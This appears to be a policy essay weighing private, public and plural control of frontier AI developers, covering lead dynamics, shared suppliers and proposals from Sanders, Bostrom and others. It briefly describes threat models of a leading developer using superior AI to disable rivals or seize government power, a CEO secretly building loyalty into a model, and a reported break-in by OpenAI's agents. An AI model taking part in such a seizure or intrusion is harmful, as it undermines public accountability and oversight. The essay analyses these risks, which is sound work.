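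Grogan, by contrast, argues that large training budgets give no lasting advantage. He notes that OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and got a better model by improving the later stages. But his combative, unreviewed preprint also says that open-weight models have reached frontier performance, which Epoch AI's measurements contradict.

Goldstein and Salib make the stronger argument about prices. The industry has several strong competitors, newcomers have overtaken an incumbent, and customers can get last year's best performance at a fraction of the original price. But this doesn't show that rivals could resist an abuse of power, because a developer six months behind the leader can keep prices down without being able to stop the leader from doing anything else.

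In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only about 1% of it as profit. Competition has removed the companies' power over prices, yet Goldstein and Salib still describe them as "immensely powerful".

### How a short lead could become decisive

A lead of a few months matters little if all developers advance at the same speed, but it could matter a great deal if AI begins to do AI research and the leader reaches that point first.

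Suppose the leader is four months ahead and builds a system that makes its research ten times faster. Its rival, still working at the old speed, needs four months to build an equivalent system. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old speed, so the gap between them grows from four months of progress to 40.

Forty months is roughly the time between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, so the leader would have something like Fable while its closest rival had something like GPT-4.

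Once the rival also speeds up tenfold, it can cover those 40 months of progress in four months, so it is still only four months behind by the calendar, as it was at the start. The danger is that the leader could use its far better systems during those four months to disable its rivals or take control of a government, which would make its lead decisive. If it first needs years to build factories and weapons, the rival has time to catch up.

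The gap depends on how long the rival goes without the faster research methods. If the leader starts *L* months ahead and its research becomes *s* times faster, and the rival gets the same speed-up *t* months later, the gap at that point is *L* + (*s* − 1)*t* months of progress at the old rate. The table uses a starting lead of four months.

| Speed-up | Rival gets it after 1 month | Rival gets it after 4 months |
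|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 8 months | 20 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 40 months |

If the leader sold its research system to everyone, *t* would stay short, but keeping the system for itself would make *t* longer unless rivals stole the system or hired away the people who built it. Access to the best research systems may therefore matter more to pluralism than the gap between public models.

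The example is simpler than reality. AI is likely to take over research tasks gradually, so a close rival would already have part of the speed-up while catching up. Research also needs experiments, which take time on scarce chips, so a company with ten times as many researchers would not get ten times the results if they all shared the same computers.

The most recent big change in methods gives some idea of how fast rivals copy one another. OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek passed the score of the better one, o1-mini, in January 2025, followed by Anthropic in February and Google in March. The three competitors therefore took four to seven months to match that score, and OpenAI had released a stronger model in the meantime. A four-month delay is realistic, at least for a method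 that a company reveals by selling a product.

Progress sped up around the same time. Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a change Epoch links to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The pace can therefore nearly double within a couple of years without one company pulling away from the others, though the faster pace is not evidence that AI was speeding up research.

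Evidence that AI is doing AI research comes mainly from the companies developing it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

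Those two findings are compatible. If the index measured shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 90% to make research ten times faster. The remaining human work limits the overall speed, so AI's share could rise for some time before research became dramatically faster, and most of the speed-up would come late in that rise.

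Tests of the relevant skills have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes one in which AI systems work for weeks without help to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. In another, models play a complex board game repeatedly, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learn from their mistakes, as a researcher must when most experiments fail.

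The overall rate of progress shows no sign of a runaway leader. Epoch AI describes the rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 as linear, and Anthropic's index was climbing during the last few months of that period. Progress could still accelerate later, because research that Claude led in August may take months to appear in a released model. For now, the evidence supports a modest speed-up that several companies probably share. It gives little reason for confidence about 2027 or 2028, when the pluralist argument must also hold.

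### Shared suppliers and investors

Companies can be equally capable and still depend on the same few suppliers. Marciniak makes this point about the AI market, where customers can choose among several models that may all run on one company's cloud or chips.

Chips are the most obvious case, because Nvidia dominates the market. Google designs its own chips and Anthropic has committed to buying Amazon's, so if Nvidia refused to sell, some developers would suffer much more than others. But even these alternatives depend on a few other suppliers. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Goldstein and Salib, who see no monopoly in AI models, accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated.

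Cloud companies rent out the data centres in which many developers train and run their models. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue, and certain rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' cloud services.

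The FTC staff worried that these terms could make it harder for the developers to change providers and for other companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers. They also noted that a cloud company could learn sensitive technical and business information about its partner. They did not find that the partnerships broke the law.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, Grogan writes, and Anthropic spends money on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon therefore gains from both the rising value of its shares and the sales. He argues that this removes the usual pressure from investors to keep costs down, since an investor that also sells computing capacity benefits when the developer buys more.

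In his account, the industry has split into two blocs, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. Investments in the past year have made these blocs less independent of each other, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Goldstein and Salib point out, however, that Microsoft and OpenAI are in conflict about as often as they cooperate. A minority shareholder cannot order a company to keep quiet. But a shareholder in two rival developers would lose money if one of them exposed a scandal that damaged the whole industry. A shareholder that also supplied their computing capacity could use it to pressure them.

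Suppliers could also use that position to prevent harm. A cloud company may notice that a customer is doing something dangerous and can cut off its service, which no rival developer can do. This is countervailing power of the kind Galbraith described. Whether it protects the public depends on the supplier's interests, and a supplier that owns shares in its customer has a reason to ignore the danger.

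Two acquisitions in 2026 reduced the number of independent companies around the developers. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Hugging Face, which announced the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, would belong to a company that supplies and invests in OpenAI. If a similar break-in happened, Hugging Face's owner would have a financial interest in how the public heard about it.

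SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that lets customers choose among models from several developers. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. OpenAI and SpaceX are still rivals, which is good for independence between developers. But the purchase made a neutral marketplace part of one competitor's business, and customers who used it to compare or switch between models stood to lose some of their choice.

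### Counting centers of power

A better measure of protection than the number of companies is the smallest number of people or organizations that would have to agree before every capable rival fell silent or stopped resisting. That number depends on the type of abuse.

The number of developers that count as rivals depends on how capable a rival must be. On the August scores, two developers were within a month of the frontier, four within six months and eight within eight months. Perhaps only the first two could resist an attack by the best system. All eight might be able to recognize and expose an abuse, and so might a university or a newspaper with an open-weight model.

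The next step is to check whether anyone could stop several developers at once. If the chief executive of one company tried to seize power, he would have to win over or defeat each of the other seven developers, which have separate managements, unless he could work through a supplier or investor they share. Alibaba, for example, owns part of Moonshot AI, so a cautious reader might count the two as one developer.

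Five of the eight developers are American, and if the abuse came from the US government, a secrecy order could cover all five. The other three are in China, where a single government has similar power over them. If both governments wanted to hide an abuse, the eight developers could amount to two centers of power.

A shared supplier that can cut off a developer within days has more power over it than one that can only refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. That power also depends on how easily the developer can switch, so a company with two cloud providers and chips from different designers is harder to cut off than one that relies on a single partner.

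This also gives a way to judge proposed changes. Breaking one company into three under the same investors and suppliers might add very little, even though the number of developers would rise by two. Giving an existing developer a second source of computing capacity could do more, because one organization could no longer shut the developer down.

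## The case for public control

Supporters of public control think private companies answer to the wrong people. They think having more private companies would not change this, because keeping developers separate does not determine whom each one answers to.

### The argument from democratic accountability

Decisions about AI could affect everyone's work, safety and political rights, so supporters of public control think the people who make them should answer to the public. The executives who make these decisions answer to owners and investors, while governments answer to voters, who can remove them. Public control would therefore let the public overrule AI developers.

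Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argued for public control of AI in a June 2026 press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He objected that a few technology billionaires were deciding the future of AI "with no democratic input", and he wanted the public to be able to slow AI down.

Supporters often add that the public helped create AI. Models learned from books, videos and posts by millions of people, and governments paid for much of the early research, as the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley points out in Daily Maverick. But this is a reason to share the money, which a government can do without controlling the companies. For example, Alaska's state fund, which grew out of oil revenue, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 without requiring public control of the oil companies.

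OpenAI answers to its foundation as well as its investors, and Anthropic to its trust as well as its investors. Both companies also have to obey the courts. But voters don't choose the foundation's directors or the trustees, so a supporter of public control can still say that the companies answer to very few people.

The claim that governments answer to voters needs qualification. An American government answers only to Americans, and Bostrom objects that nationalization would exclude most of the world. Officials can also acquire control of a company without consulting voters. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholdings but complain that public debate played little or no role in the Trump administration's acquisitions. They argue that a public stake serves democracy only if the public has a say in how the government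 acquires and uses it.

### What each proposal would transfer

Four American proposals would give the government very different things.

Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over whole AI companies without paying their owners. He restated his position in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call to rescue the industry. Some were thinking of France, which paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Ackerman considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and its control a question of sovereignty. He also argues that outsiders can't see into the companies, so they can't tell whether executives' warnings of catastrophe are sincere or a way to raise the share price. That is a good reason for inspections, but the state could give inspectors the legal power to look inside a company without owning it.

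Ackerman's legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work. Broad use of it could give the government effective command of a developer. It does not let a president take the developer's shares, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. Confiscation would probably need a new law, which the owners would challenge in court.

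Senator Sanders would give the government half of each large AI company. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, halving the existing owners' stake. The government would also receive a portion of any shares issued later, to keep its stake at 50%.

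The tax would cover every class of shares, so founders could not keep control through special voting shares. Anthropic would presumably have to issue the government a share to match the founders' special one.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would also appoint directors to each company's board in proportion to the government's stake, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). (The headline is wrong about the payment, which would be yearly.) These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of the company's other shareholders.

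Half the votes would let the commission block any decision that needs a majority. It could not outvote all the other shareholders together, but some small investors never vote, so it would usually win votes.

Sanders puts the value of the fund at about $7 trillion and would pay out 5% of it, or $350 billion, each year. That is a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to raise this money by selling shares. Selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce its stake in each company from 50% to about 30% after ten years, so the payments could gradually reduce the public's control.

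The third plan would take effect only after a crash. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose splitting the two companies into research and computing. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities, and regulators would cap their prices. Staff would earn civil-service pay.

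Schneier and Sanders expect OpenAI and Anthropic to struggle because models lose their value within months and rivals offer similar ones for free. This is in tension with the argument from accountability, because if anyone can get a comparable model elsewhere, the two companies have less power for the public to control. Schneier and Sanders's case rests more on saving something useful from a bankruptcy than on stopping a dangerous concentration of power.

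The remaining proposal would leave the companies privately owned. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by Sitaraman and Pascal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, calls for the government to build its own data centres, train its own models and hire the people to run them. Private developers would still operate, under rules like those for railways and electricity companies. One rule would require a cloud provider to serve all customers on equal terms, and another could stop one company from owning chip design, cloud services and models together.

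| Proposal | What the government would get | What would happen to the owners | Effect on the number of independent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | Whole companies | They would lose everything | Fewer, if one agency ran them all |
| Senator Sanders | Half the shares, votes and board seats | They would keep half | Same number, with a shared half-owner |
| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic, if markets reject them | The crash would already have cost them most of their money | Fewer, if the two laboratories worked as one |
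| Sitaraman and Pascal | New public systems and wider regulatory powers | They would keep their companies | One more, if the public developer caught up |

Only the Vanderbilt plan could add a developer. Schneier and Sanders would replace much of the competition between developers with scientific cooperation. That would save the cost of training similar models twice, but it would remove the independence that makes rivals useful as a check.

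### OpenAI's offer and the November 2026 elections

OpenAI made a much smaller offer, proposing to give the US government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported the proposal on 2 July, when the talks were at an early stage. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

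A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government almost no control, because a shareholder of that size can't block ordinary decisions and the OpenAI foundation appoints the board. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, the rate in Senator Sanders's plan, each American would receive only about $6 annually.

The offer might still have affected OpenAI's independence. CNBC described it as an attempt to defuse political pressure in Washington. In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick saw it as a cut the president was demanding in return for not attacking the company. If he is right, the stake would have made OpenAI more accountable to the president but not to the public.

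Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The next day OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a policy agenda that included enforceable safety standards, employee ownership and profit-sharing. Neither Jolyen's account of the agenda, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (2026), nor Portfolio's earlier report on the company's plans for a Democratic House, *Szép csendben az OpenAI már készül az amerikai politikai fordulatra* (2026), mentions a government stake. No agreement on the 5% stake has become public, and the idea seems to have lapsed for now.

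Senator Sanders's bill has not advanced either. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and, as of the summer, no action after the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so he would have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027. Sanders told NPR in November that he would introduce several AI bills in 2027 and that he wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, but NPR's report, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), does not mention the fund.

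The elections improve the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He likes the general idea of public stakes and has called it "almost a partnership with the American public", but a half stake in every large AI company goes far beyond anything he has proposed.

The markets have made a takeover on Schneier and Sanders's terms less likely. On the Thursday after the elections, US shares lost about $2.5 trillion as investors worried that Democrats would slow the construction of data centres. Some investors doubted that Anthropic could list that month, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Two weeks later, Anthropic completed its record share sale.

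### Whether voters would stay in charge

The most serious objection to public control is that it could destroy the accountability it depends on. Voters can control a government partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and AI could replace those people. A government that is fully accountable when it takes over AI development could therefore be unaccountable ten years later.

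Supporters can reply that private ownership does not remove this danger, because a government can also buy obedient AI systems from a company. They can add that a legislature can better limit the state's use of AI if its own experts understand the technology.

This reply works only in part, because a company can turn down a government contract. Sitaraman and Pascal consider the government's freedom from such refusals an advantage of public AI. They worry about dependence on powerful individuals such as Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites Ukraine relied on in the war with Russia. For someone worried about a seizure of power, however, a supplier's ability to refuse is a safeguard, and a state-run developer would find it much harder to refuse a president.

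The proposals differ in how much power they would give the president. Ackerman's relies on a presidential power, so a takeover under it would put AI development under the White House unless Congress arranged otherwise. Schneier and Sanders would spread the data centres among local and regional owners, and Senator Sanders would put a commission between the president and the companies.

The commission would be only as independent as its members. One party could hold four of the seven seats, enough to win every vote. The members would also need protection from dismissal, which a statute may not guarantee. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for misconduct or neglect.

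### Finding the staff

Governments may also lack the people to run a frontier developer. In the Vanderbilt paper, Sitaraman and Pascal hoped for a "more affordable mission-driven staff". Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked in government supercomputing and in the AI industry, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* that no such staff exists in AI. He thinks people will keep leaving government for industry until government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

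Private laboratories can pay far more than the government. The main US civil-service scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want more money will leave. Their plan assumes that a crash will reduce what private laboratories can pay, but Google and Meta could keep hiring with profits from their other businesses.

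Contractors run nearly all of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not civil servants and fall outside the civil-service pay scale. Lockwood cites the laboratory system as proof that the government can build advanced computing through partnerships. Hiring through contractors would suit Schneier and Sanders's plan better than the civil-service pay they propose.

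Senator Sanders's plan largely avoids the hiring problem because the companies would keep their staff. But employees who own shares would lose half their stake in the company, and some might move abroad or to a start-up too small to owe the tax.

Sitaraman and Pascal's argument for public staff is more modest and stronger. The government has relied on contractors for so long that it struggles to judge what it is buying, and they cite the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website as an example. A few hundred capable engineers could evaluate private models and investigate incidents, even if they could not build the world's best system.

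Schneier and Sanders point to public laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can develop AI models. Switzerland has gone furthest towards building a large model independently. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

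By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the Swiss team used roughly a third as much computation as OpenAI.

Better training methods made up for part of that difference. The Swiss team reported that Apertus scored close to Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on general tests of language understanding. Llama 3.1 had come out 14 months earlier, so Apertus was more than a year behind the best open-weight models when it was released, and further behind the closed ones.

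Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model, with extra emphasis on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first ones from scratch but built later versions on open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Those companies cannot take back models that AI Singapore has already downloaded, but they could decide not to release new ones.

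All three laboratories had small budgets by the industry's standards and mainly aimed to serve local languages or open research, so they are a poor test of what a rich government could do if it tried to lead. They do show that public bodies can recruit teams able to train a large model. Like other trailing models, theirs could help people expose an abuse but not resist a frontier system.

The United States has a smaller effort, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. It was still a pilot when Sitaraman and Pascal wrote. They complained that it supported few projects and depended on private companies, and so was not truly public.

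### An owner that also regulates

A government that owns AI companies would lose money whenever its own safety rules hurt them. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would also have an incentive never to let them fail. The usual American example of this conflict of interest is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

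A rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10% would cost Senator Sanders's $7 trillion fund $700 billion and cut each American's yearly payment by about $100. Voters would then have a personal reason to oppose the rule, so public payments could weaken the pressure for regulation among the people who are supposed to hold the government to account.

The senator's bill addresses some of this. The public directors would have to pursue safety even at the expense of profit, and the commission could not use the fund's money to bail out a company. But the directors would also have to protect the companies' solvency, and these duties could conflict if a safety measure were costly. Putting the shares and the safety rules under different agencies would help, although both agencies might still answer to the same president.

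Wilkins and Tucker reply that public shareholdings are common abroad, citing Volkswagen and Renault. They say such stakes help keep jobs in the country and align companies with national interests. The German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes, but that did not stop the company from cheating on diesel emissions tests for years, until American researchers and regulators exposed it in 2015. Public ownership may not have caused this, since carmakers without a state shareholder also cheated.

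A shared owner would also make rival developers less independent. US law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. Under Senator Sanders's bill, different people would sit on each board, but they would all represent the same owner and pursue the same goals. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The Forum also expects companies to use their public directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

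Public directors could nonetheless see unreleased models and internal decisions that rivals can't. Suppose, as before, that four independent rivals would all fail to expose an abuse 24% of the time, and that public directors would expose half of those cases. Abuses would then stay hidden 12% of the time if nobody could silence the directors and rivals together. But if the government used its position in every company to try to silence them all, and succeeded more than about 14% of the time, abuses would stay hidden at least as often as with the rivals alone (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.12 ≈ 0.24). Silencing them all would be harder if each director had a legal right to go to Congress or a court without the commission's permission.

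## The case for private ownership

Like many supporters of public control, defenders of private ownership worry that a government could use AI to escape accountability to its voters. They conclude that the government should not own the developers. They think a private company protects people simply by being separate from the state, whatever its owners intend.

### Friedman's argument

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for keeping economic power apart from political power. He had set out its premises in an earlier essay, where he argued that political freedom needs protection against concentrated power, which requires "largely independent loci of power". In his view, political power tends to concentrate, but economic power can stay dispersed if a competitive market organizes it, so private wealth can offset the power of the state. If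 the same people hold both kinds of power, everyone else depends on their goodwill.

Friedman's main example is publishing a dissident magazine. Where the government runs most of the economy, someone who wants to bring back capitalism has to raise money from government employees and buy paper from a government supplier. In a market economy, a socialist needs only a few rich backers or enough readers, and the paper merchant doesn't know what the buyer will print.

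AI fits this example badly. A private AI company can usually see what its customers ask for, and it can refuse to help them. If it refuses a dissident, he can still use AI only if another company will serve him or he can run an open-weight model himself. His protection comes from having a choice of suppliers, which private ownership alone does not guarantee.

Friedman accepted that an exchange is truly voluntary only when people have nearly equivalent alternatives. He also accepted that free markets do not guarantee political freedom, giving nineteenth-century Russia and Japan as examples. But he claimed that, historically, no country had enjoyed much political freedom without a good deal of economic freedom.

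The essay *Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman* objects that this claim is too imprecise to prove or disprove, which is a serious problem for anyone applying it to AI. Many democracies have owned railways, banks or oil companies and stayed free, so even if Friedman is right about whole economies, his claim doesn't show that state ownership of one industry is dangerous. The danger of state-owned AI depends on whether it would give a government much more power than a railway does.

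Friedman was less sure about monopolies. For a natural monopoly he saw three options, all bad: private monopoly, public monopoly and public regulation. He reluctantly preferred private monopoly "if tolerable", because technology changes and governments are slow to dismantle what they have set up. For example, the United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from the railways, but the Commission later shielded them from competition by lorries.

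Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* makes the same point about Facebook, which some politicians wanted to regulate as a utility. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022 without any government takeover. But a product can lose its dominance without its owner losing power. Instagram, which belongs to the same company as Facebook, became more popular with teenagers over those years, and Mark Zuckerberg still controls both.

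Friedman also made an exception for powerful monopolies that supply something essential, where he thought regulation or public ownership might be the lesser evil even in the short run. A developer with a decisive lead would surely qualify. His argument therefore supports private ownership much more strongly when there are several developers than when there is one.

### Open global investment

Bostrom gives a more detailed defence of private ownership, specific to AI. He thinks today's industry already roughly resembles his four-part "open global investment" model, and he wants it to match the model more closely.

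The first is **wide international shareholding**, open even to the governments of rival powers such as China. Pension funds, charities and state investment funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest. Bostrom hopes that foreign investors with a share of the profits and some of the votes would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it.

Those investors would need protection against expropriation. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Since the government could break that promise, the company could also put data centres and intellectual property abroad.

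Bostrom even suggests giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, which they would use to send the regular messages that the American data centres need to keep running. Suppose nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four. The data centres would keep running if five countries withheld their messages, but would shut down if six did. This would give the key holders real power against the host government, which is why the United States would probably refuse it.

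**Strengthened company governance** would mean a board that meets more often than most and has its own resources for internal oversight. The company could be a public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom to put a public mission ahead of profit. Bostrom would also like nonprofits to own a significant portion of the shares.

The last part is government regulation. The host government could ban an unsafe product, vet technical staff, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. Bostrom expects AI to change faster than officials can write rules, so he suggests holding regular meetings with a government task force or placing officials inside the company.

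In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said this arrangement has something of a "dual veto". A project would need the approval of both the company and the government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's.

The two vetoes are useful only if the company and the government decide independently. Bostrom's remedy for slow regulation, an unusually close link between them, would make independent decisions less likely. He also points out that the US government has great control over private arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin, because it is their main customer, grants their security clearances and stations staff in their factories. A veto also stops only plans that somebody submits for approval. A chief executive who was building a secret loyalty into a model would not ask permission, so the government would have to find out by other means.

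Bostrom argues that American property law would protect investors better than a treaty would. Britain and the United States agreed during the Second World War to keep cooperating on atomic energy afterwards, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can also override a treaty by passing a later law. By contrast, even foreign shareholders can sue for the compensation that the Constitution guarantees to owners. But this right mainly protects their money. A government willing to pay could still take the company, which would then stop being an independent check on the government.

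Bostrom's whole case for private ownership is compatible with a single AI company, because he takes no side between one company and several.

In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Mowshowitz compared these conditions with the actual industry. He found that Google's shares, at least, were widely held, but asked how anyone would make the shares secure. He saw neither the stronger company governance nor the government framework. Since then, SpaceX and Anthropic have listed on the stock market, and the voluntary accord has provided a limited version of the framework.

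Even Anthropic's record share sale put only 5% to 6% of the company on the market, based on the share count implied by the headline valuation.

### The inequality calculation

Bostrom argues that his model would distribute AI more equally than nationalization would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

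He supposes that under nationalization every American would have an equal stake in the project and nobody else would have any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. For his own model, he uses the global distribution of shares, which no standard database measures precisely. He estimates its Gini coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92, because the coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89 and shares are more concentrated than wealth in general.

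That estimate may be too low, because most people in the world may own no shares. If a fraction *f* of people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − *f*(1 − *g*). The table shows how equal the owners' holdings would have to be to give Bostrom's figure of 0.90, and at what point his model would be no more equal than the American project.

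| Share of people who own stock | Gini among owners that gives 0.90 worldwide | Gini among owners that matches the American project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

If only a tenth of the world's people owned shares, the worldwide figure would be 0.90 even if they all owned equal amounts, and higher if they didn't. Holdings are far from equal in the United States, where the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares. Bostrom's comparison therefore depends on how many people own shares indirectly, through pension funds and state investment funds, and on how one divides those holdings among them.

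The calculation also measures ownership, not control. In Bostrom's example, the company issues shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and he suggests the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. If one share in every thousand had 1,000 votes and the rest had one each, the holders of 0.1% of the company would cast just over half the votes (1,000 against 999).

If a handful of people held those special shares, and the other votes were distributed as unequally as Bostrom thinks shares are, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.95 to 0.96. That would eliminate nearly all of his model's advantage over nationalization.

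Bostrom says these vote numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread too. He also generously assumes that ordinary Americans would have equal influence over a nationalized project. In practice they would not. Congress, for example, barely oversaw the Manhattan Project. Taxes on the companies' profits could spread the gains further, including to people who own no shares.

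The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to whether anyone can stop an abuse of power. Americans could vote out a government that misused a national project, even though the rest of the world had no say. Millions of small shareholders around the world could own most of a company and still be unable to remove a founder with 51% of the votes.

Shares also become widely held only late in a company's growth. One commenter on Bostrom's paper had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because of the dangers of AI. The commenter objected that Bostrom's plan would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% tax on income or capital gains above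 $1 trillion.

### Politicized AI

In an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership, including the minority stakes that some officials have discussed. He worries most about competition and speech. People increasingly get information from AI models, so an official who can influence a model's design can also influence what people learn about the government.

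Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that a government with that kind of influence over an AI company could press it to change its models' outputs.

Thierer also quotes David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser. Sacks warned that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". Such a merger can suit both sides because officials get a tool for influencing the public and the company gets protection from competitors. Thierer expects companies to spend their effort pleasing politicians once their success depends on them.

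Private ownership doesn't prevent political pressure, however, as another of Thierer's examples shows. He accuses Brendan Carr, the head of the US broadcasting regulator, of threatening to revoke private broadcasters' licences because Carr disliked coverage of the Iran war and a talk-show host's jokes about Trump. But a private broadcaster can fight a threat in court or complain about it on air. If the government had its own directors on the board, it could apply the same pressure in a meeting that nobody else saw.

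The economist Jeremy Nighohossian gives a more everyday example of political bias in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The developers of a government model would have to decide which sources it trusts, and they might give *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times* more weight depending on who was in power. He was criticizing a proposal for a public model that would compete with private ones. Users who disliked that model's answers could switch to a private one, so his objection applies much more strongly to a government monopoly.

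Private owners can slant a model too. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper accused xAI of biasing its model, Grok, towards the Republican Party. Users can switch away from Grok as well, which helps as long as the other companies don't slant their models the same way.

### The privileged position of business

The political scientist Charles Lindblom challenged the idea that private wealth is a harmless check on government. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a "privileged position" in democracies. Politicians need a growing economy to win elections, but private companies decide whether to invest and hire. Politicians therefore avoid policies that would discourage companies from doing so. The blog Think in the Morning describes the result as an indirect veto over public policy.

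Companies can exert this influence without lobbying or conspiring. If a new law makes data centres less profitable, each company has its own reason to build fewer, and the government faces a slowdown. Having more developers would not help much, because the same law would affect all of them. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's idea to Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

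Friedman and Lindblom agree that private wealth limits what governments can do. Friedman was thinking of a government that wanted to silence its critics, while Lindblom was thinking of one trying to carry out what people had voted for. A company independent enough to resist efforts to silence critics can often resist policies that voters chose, too.

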